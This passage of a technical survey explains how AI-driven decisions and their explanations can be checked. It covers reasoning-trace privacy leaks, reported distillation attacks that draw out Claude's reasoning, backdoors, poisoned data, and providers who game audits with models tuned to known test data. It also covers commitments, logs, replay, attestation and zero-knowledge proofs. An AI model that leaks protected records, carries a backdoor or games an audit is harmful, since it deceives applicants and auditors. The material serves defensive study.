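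*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (November 2026) tested models that had access to other people's protected records. Across four model families, 3–49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. For one model, Qwen3 8B, turning on reasoning reduced leaks in the answers from 55% to 42%, so a test that examined only the answers would have recorded an improvement. But 65% of its replies leaked something when the reasoning was counted too.

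One model reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Most models also reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searches for the original wording could miss those leaks.

*Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. It reports that once a model has access to private data, it tends to use the data freely while working out what to say. The study also found that leaks in answers were not simply a consequence of leaks in the reasoning, so removing personal data from the reasoning may not keep it out of the answer.

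In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), agents could combine harmless-looking pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. With reasoning turned on, the share of final answers that leaked such a conclusion fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning. The paper suggests that reasoning makes a model better both at drawing sensitive conclusions and at keeping them out of its answers.

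### Copying a model through its reasoning

Reasoning text is also valuable to competitors, who can use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it without permission. Explanations of a scoring model help someone copying it find its decision boundary, whereas worked reasoning gives the competitor's language model examples of how to solve problems.

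Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. It reports more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Attempts to obtain reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out |
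| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None described; it targeted coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic bases these accusations on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence. However, Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

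The average account made only about 700 exchanges, so only a strict limit on each account would stop such a campaign. Anthropic instead looks for coordinated accounts and for requests designed to draw out reasoning. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training copies without making them worse for customers.

Withholding a model's original reasoning offers limited protection against copying, as DeepSeek's alleged method shows. Claude's after-the-fact reconstruction of its reasoning may not match what actually produced the answer, so it can be too unfaithful for an investigator to rely on. It can still be useful for training a copy, as long as it describes a good way of reaching the answer.

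### Should developers hide the reasoning?

Dziemian and colleagues note that developers of leading models typically don't show users the raw reasoning. One reason to hide it is that reasoning about one customer may contain another person's records, and instructions to leave them out don't work reliably. Publishing it also gives competitors free training material. Users may also trust the text too much, because it looks like a complete record of the model's thinking but isn't one.

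Hiding the reasoning text also removes evidence. Someone whose assistant has obeyed a malicious email sees only a normal-looking answer, although the reasoning might have mentioned the instruction. AgentTracer's drop in accuracy suggests that investigators lose information too. Visible reasoning can also expose an operator's influence that the answers alone might not reveal. The Decoder reports that Grok 4's reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts when users asked about subjects such as abortion and immigration.

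Showing a summary of the reasoning text is a weak compromise. Gemini's summaries leaked passwords, so summarising doesn't reliably protect secrets. Summarising also adds a step at which an explanation can become unfaithful, because the summary may omit the one sentence that mentioned the attacker's instruction.

The arguments for secrecy mostly concern who can read the reasoning text, not whether it should be kept. A developer can withhold raw reasoning from the public and still store it, protected like other personal records, for investigators who need it after an incident. Anyone trying to copy the model then has no reasoning text to train on, and only people who already have permission to see the case can read what the text reveals. But the developer still controls the evidence, which is a problem if the developer is under suspicion, as xAI was in the Grok case. A lender that rents its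 assistant should therefore agree in advance who stores the reasoning, for how long, and who can demand to see it.

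## Checking an explanation without trusting its source

Evidence may be false even when it was agreed in advance who would store it. An attacker may have altered a lender's files without its knowledge, or a dishonest lender may hand over false files on purpose. Several checks reduce how much an applicant or auditor has to take on trust. Each rules out some, but not all, of the explanations that would otherwise fit the evidence.

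### Fixing the model in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets the owner of some data publish a fingerprint of it while keeping the data secret. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a calculation that takes a message m and a random number ρ and returns com = Commit(m; ρ). The commitment must be hiding, which means com reveals nothing about m, and binding, which means nobody can feasibly make the same com fit a different message.

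Without the random number, a competitor could easily guess the lender's formula. If each of its three weights is a whole number from −10 to 10, there are only 21³ = 9,261 possible formulas, and the competitor could fingerprint each one until it found a match. Mixing in a long random number creates far too many combinations to try.

Suppose the lender publishes its fingerprint in January, decides on applications in March and faces an audit in June. At the audit, it must produce a formula and a random number that reproduce the January fingerprint. Suppose also that it secretly takes 6 points off everyone in the east of the city. If it committed to the model with that rule, the auditor will see the rule. If it committed to a version without the rule, that version will approve the applicant from the east, contradicting the refusal letter. Without a commitment, the lender could find out what the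 auditor knew before choosing which version to show.

The check assumes that everyone sees the same fingerprint and that the lender can't replace it. A commitment alone doesn't show that the lender used the committed model, or that the model is sound. Theft does little to weaken the commitment, because a thief who copies the model and the random number still can't make the fingerprint fit another model. Losing the random number is worse, since nobody can then match the model to the fingerprint.

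### Signatures and append-only records

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends digitally signing claims about a model's fingerprint, origin and properties, such as a test score. For a large model, the producer lists the fingerprint of every file and signs the list. Users recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the signed list.

A valid signature shows that nobody changed the files between signing and checking. CoSAI's guidance warns that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature every time someone uses the model. Signing has begun to spread, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable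 Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. But a corrupt supplier can sign a tampered explanation package as easily as a sound one, and the signature then shows only who supplied it.

A thief who steals the lender's key in May can sign a letter and date it March. An append-only log exposes the false date, because people can add entries to it but can't change or remove old ones. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes such a log, Rekor, which is public and records when people sign models. If the lender logged its letters this way, the forged one would have an entry from May or no entry.

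Such logs typically combine the fingerprints of entries in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one final fingerprint covers everything. Changing any old entry would change the final fingerprint. To show that a letter is among a million entries, the log's operator needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints, which anyone can use to recompute the final one. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so outsiders have to compare final fingerprints.

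A log can also help applicants prove that their copy of a file is genuine, if the lender logs the file's fingerprint with the decision. But an intruder who controls the lender's software can add false entries with correct dates.

### Replay by an independent party

An independent party with the necessary records can run the model again and compare the result with the recorded output. A match shows that the recorded output follows from the recorded input and model, even if the lender's computers were attacked. Anyone can do this check on paper for the lender's formula.

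Language models are harder to replay because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most probable next word. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation may not match an auditor's rerun.

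Karvonen and colleagues check whether a provider ran the expected model, while allowing for small differences in its output. Many systems choose each token (a word or part of one) by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. A verifier with the same model and seed adds the same noise, so an honest provider's choices should differ from the verifier's only because of rounding. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far its total falls below that of the expected token. A small gap suggests rounding, while repeated large gaps suggest a different model or settings. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected providers running a cruder, compressed version of the model.

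*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this rounding is predictable. Someone who knows the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together can reproduce the result exactly. Cankaya's software did this on an ordinary processor for calculations made on several types of NVIDIA chip. The exceptions were certain routines for compressed models, which add numbers in an unpredictable order. The number of requests processed together is the only one of these settings that changes from moment to moment, so recording it takes almost no extra work.

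Replay requires access to the model, which the lender may not grant. It also reproduces the effects of any false input or backdoor. If the lender chooses the seed by itself, it can run its assistant with different seeds until one produces a refusal, then record that seed. The replay would still match, so someone else needs to help choose the seed.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or alter. In hardware attestation, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs a report containing it with a key built into the chip. An applicant or auditor can compare that fingerprint with the one for the approved software. If the report also covers the input and output, it links a particular decision to the program that made it.

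*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) lists trusted execution environments among the main ways to check models that run on someone else's computers. Programs run much as usual in these environments, so attestation requires far less computation than the cryptographic proofs described below.

Attestation requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to physical tampering. This is a weakness when the operator is the suspect, because the operator has physical access to the chip, and anyone who extracts its key can sign reports about programs that never ran. Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved program has a flaw or whether the applicant's debt figure is correct.

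### An auditor with full access

An auditor with full access can investigate more kinds of compromise than anyone else. They can read the code, rerun applications with a different postcode, trace poisoned records and compare files with bank statements. But applicants have to trust the auditor, and the auditor's copies give thieves another target. Even with full access, the auditor can't reliably find a backdoor designed to be undetectable. The auditor also needs a commitment, or decision letters that applicants have kept, to tell whether the lender has handed over the real model.

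An audit can also fail if the provider knows the audit data in advance. Luck and colleagues showed that such a provider can prepare a model that scores over 99% on that data but less than 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. Commitments and proofs didn't prevent this, because the auditor did test the committed model. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. The solution is for the provider to commit to its model first and for the auditor to then test it on data the provider has never seen. Reusing that data in later audits would bring the problem back.

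### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else. It has three properties:

- Completeness: an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of passing off a false one.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

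The lender's formula allows a simple version because people can do arithmetic with some kinds of commitment. The lender publishes a separate commitment for each weight. The refused applicant has income 3, debt 4 and three years at the address, so anyone can combine three copies of the income commitment, four of the debt commitment and three of the address commitment to get a commitment to the applicant's score. The lender then reveals the score, −3, and the combined random number, so the applicant can check the score without seeing any weight. Someone with scores from several applicants could still work out the weights, as they could without a proof.

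Explaining a neural network takes much more computation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, developed a way to prove that an operator has computed a LIME explanation correctly:

1. The lender commits to the model's weights and a secret random number, and fixes LIME's settings. The network's general design is public.
2. The applicant sends an input and a random number of their own. The lender's software adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate altered copies of the input, so neither side can choose convenient copies.
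3. The lender runs the model on the copies and fits LIME's simple model to the results.
4. The applicant receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

The method saves time by checking the fitted model instead of proving every step of the search that produced it. The lender supplies a lower limit on the error of any possible fit. If that limit is 10.0 and the lender's fit has an error of 10.1, no other fit can lower the error by more than 0.1.

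Yadav and colleagues tested small networks, with two layers of 16 units, on three income and credit data sets. Each explanation used 300 altered copies. Across the versions of standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes long. They also tested BorderLIME, which first finds a nearby input with the opposite decision. This helps when an applicant is far from the cut-off, because all the nearby copies may get the same decision. The table compares matching versions of the two methods.

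| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 applications would keep a server busy for 25 hours, so proofs make an explanation service easier to overload. But an applicant who has saved a proof can still check it after the lender's records are gone, as long as the published commitment is still available.

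The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the proof, so the explanation can still reveal what the proof hides. For the lender's formula, LIME returns the weights themselves, so hiding them in the proof does not keep them secret.

### Larger models and later results

Proofs for language models are still slow. Gong and colleagues report that existing systems can prove one run of GPT-2 in about 25 seconds and one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A language model needs a separate run for each token it writes. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the larger model would take about 18 days. At that speed, proving a LIME explanation with 300 altered copies would take almost three days, even if each copy needed only one run.

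Researchers have since extended the idea. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a lighter scheme that limits the chance of passing off another model's answers as the committed model's. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values for training records, which measure each record's contribution to a model, without revealing the records. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values, so an auditor who has the model can reject any claimed value outside them.

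### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof like ExpProof's prevents the trick in the bouncer problem, because the lender can no longer make a decision with one model and explain another. But it shows only that the explanation belongs to the committed model. It would be equally valid in each of these cases:

- The model contains the supplier's backdoor.
- An intruder changed the applicant's debt from 2 to 4 before the decision.
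- The model applies its postcode rule only to realistic applications. The lender can commit to this as a single model, and a correctly computed LIME explanation will then hide the rule.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to give innocent-looking explanations would pass, and suggest adding a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost models, showing that a model was trained on a committed data set using the stated procedure. This would expose edits made to the model after training, but not poisoned data, because a model trained as stated on bad data still satisfies the proof. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes forged data sets from its guarantee.

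An applicant who suspects discrimination may find a proof about the model's behaviour more useful than a proof of an explanation. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves that a committed model's confidence matches how often it is right on reference data. A lender could similarly prove that an applicant would have received the same score with an address in the west of the city. The lender with the hidden postcode rule could not produce that proof, and the applicant wouldn't need to rely on LIME.

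### Investigating the refused loan

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant on 8 March and later discovers that an intruder had an administrator's account from 5 to 12 March. The lender committed to its formula in January, and an outside service keeps an append-only log of its decisions and the fingerprints of the files. An auditor checks the case in five steps:

1. The stored file gives the applicant's debt as 4, and its fingerprint matches the log entry from 8 March. Nobody has changed the file since the decision.
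2. The formula matches the January commitment, so neither the intruder nor the lender has replaced it.
3. A replay gives −3 and Shapley values of (−2, −6, 0), as stated in the refusal letter. The decision and its explanation follow from the file and the formula.
4. The auditor reads the formula and finds no hidden rule. With a large neural network, this question would stay open.
5. The applicant's bank statement shows a debt of 2. With that figure, the score is 3, an approval.

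The first four results are consistent with a correct refusal. The bank statement shows the error, but not who caused it. If a protected record of edits shows that the administrator's account changed the figure on 7 March, the auditor has good evidence against the intruder. Without such a record, the auditor can't rule out that a clerk mistyped the figure.

If the intruder had instead changed the debt from 4 to 6 after the decision, the fingerprint would not have matched. As long as the random number used for the fingerprint survived, the auditor could have tried other debts until 4 produced a match. This works only because so little of the file is missing.

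### What Article 15 requires

Once the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules take effect, Article 15 will require the systems they cover to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. These measures should cover prevention, detection and response.

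The article doesn't mention explanations, so it is unclear whether it covers an attack that changes only the explanation. Its duty to resist tampering concerns outsiders, not an operator who deceives applicants. It also doesn't require commitments, replay or cryptographic proofs. Harmonised standards could add detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

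In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. High-risk systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, will count as compliant if they meet the relevant conditions in that act.

### Which checks reveal which compromises

The table assumes that the lender committed to its model before the decision and logged a fingerprint of each file, and that the proof covers both the decision and its explanation.

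| Compromise | Commitment to the model | Signed, append-only log | Replay | Attestation | Auditor with full access | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File altered after the decision | No | Yes | If the result changes | If the report covers the file | If the result changes | Yes |
| False figure entered before the decision | No | If it recorded the edit | No | No | With an outside source | No |
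| Input crafted to distort its explanation | No | No | No | No | With the original input | No |
| Different model used for the explanation | With a replay or proof | No | If the result changes | If the report covers both | If the result changes | Yes |
| Tampered explanation software | No | If altered after signing | With a clean copy | If altered after approval | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor planted before the commitment | No | No | No | No | Not reliably | No |
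| Poisoned training data | No | Can help trace the source | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Records deleted | No | Shows that they existed | Not possible | No | Not without a backup | A saved proof still works |
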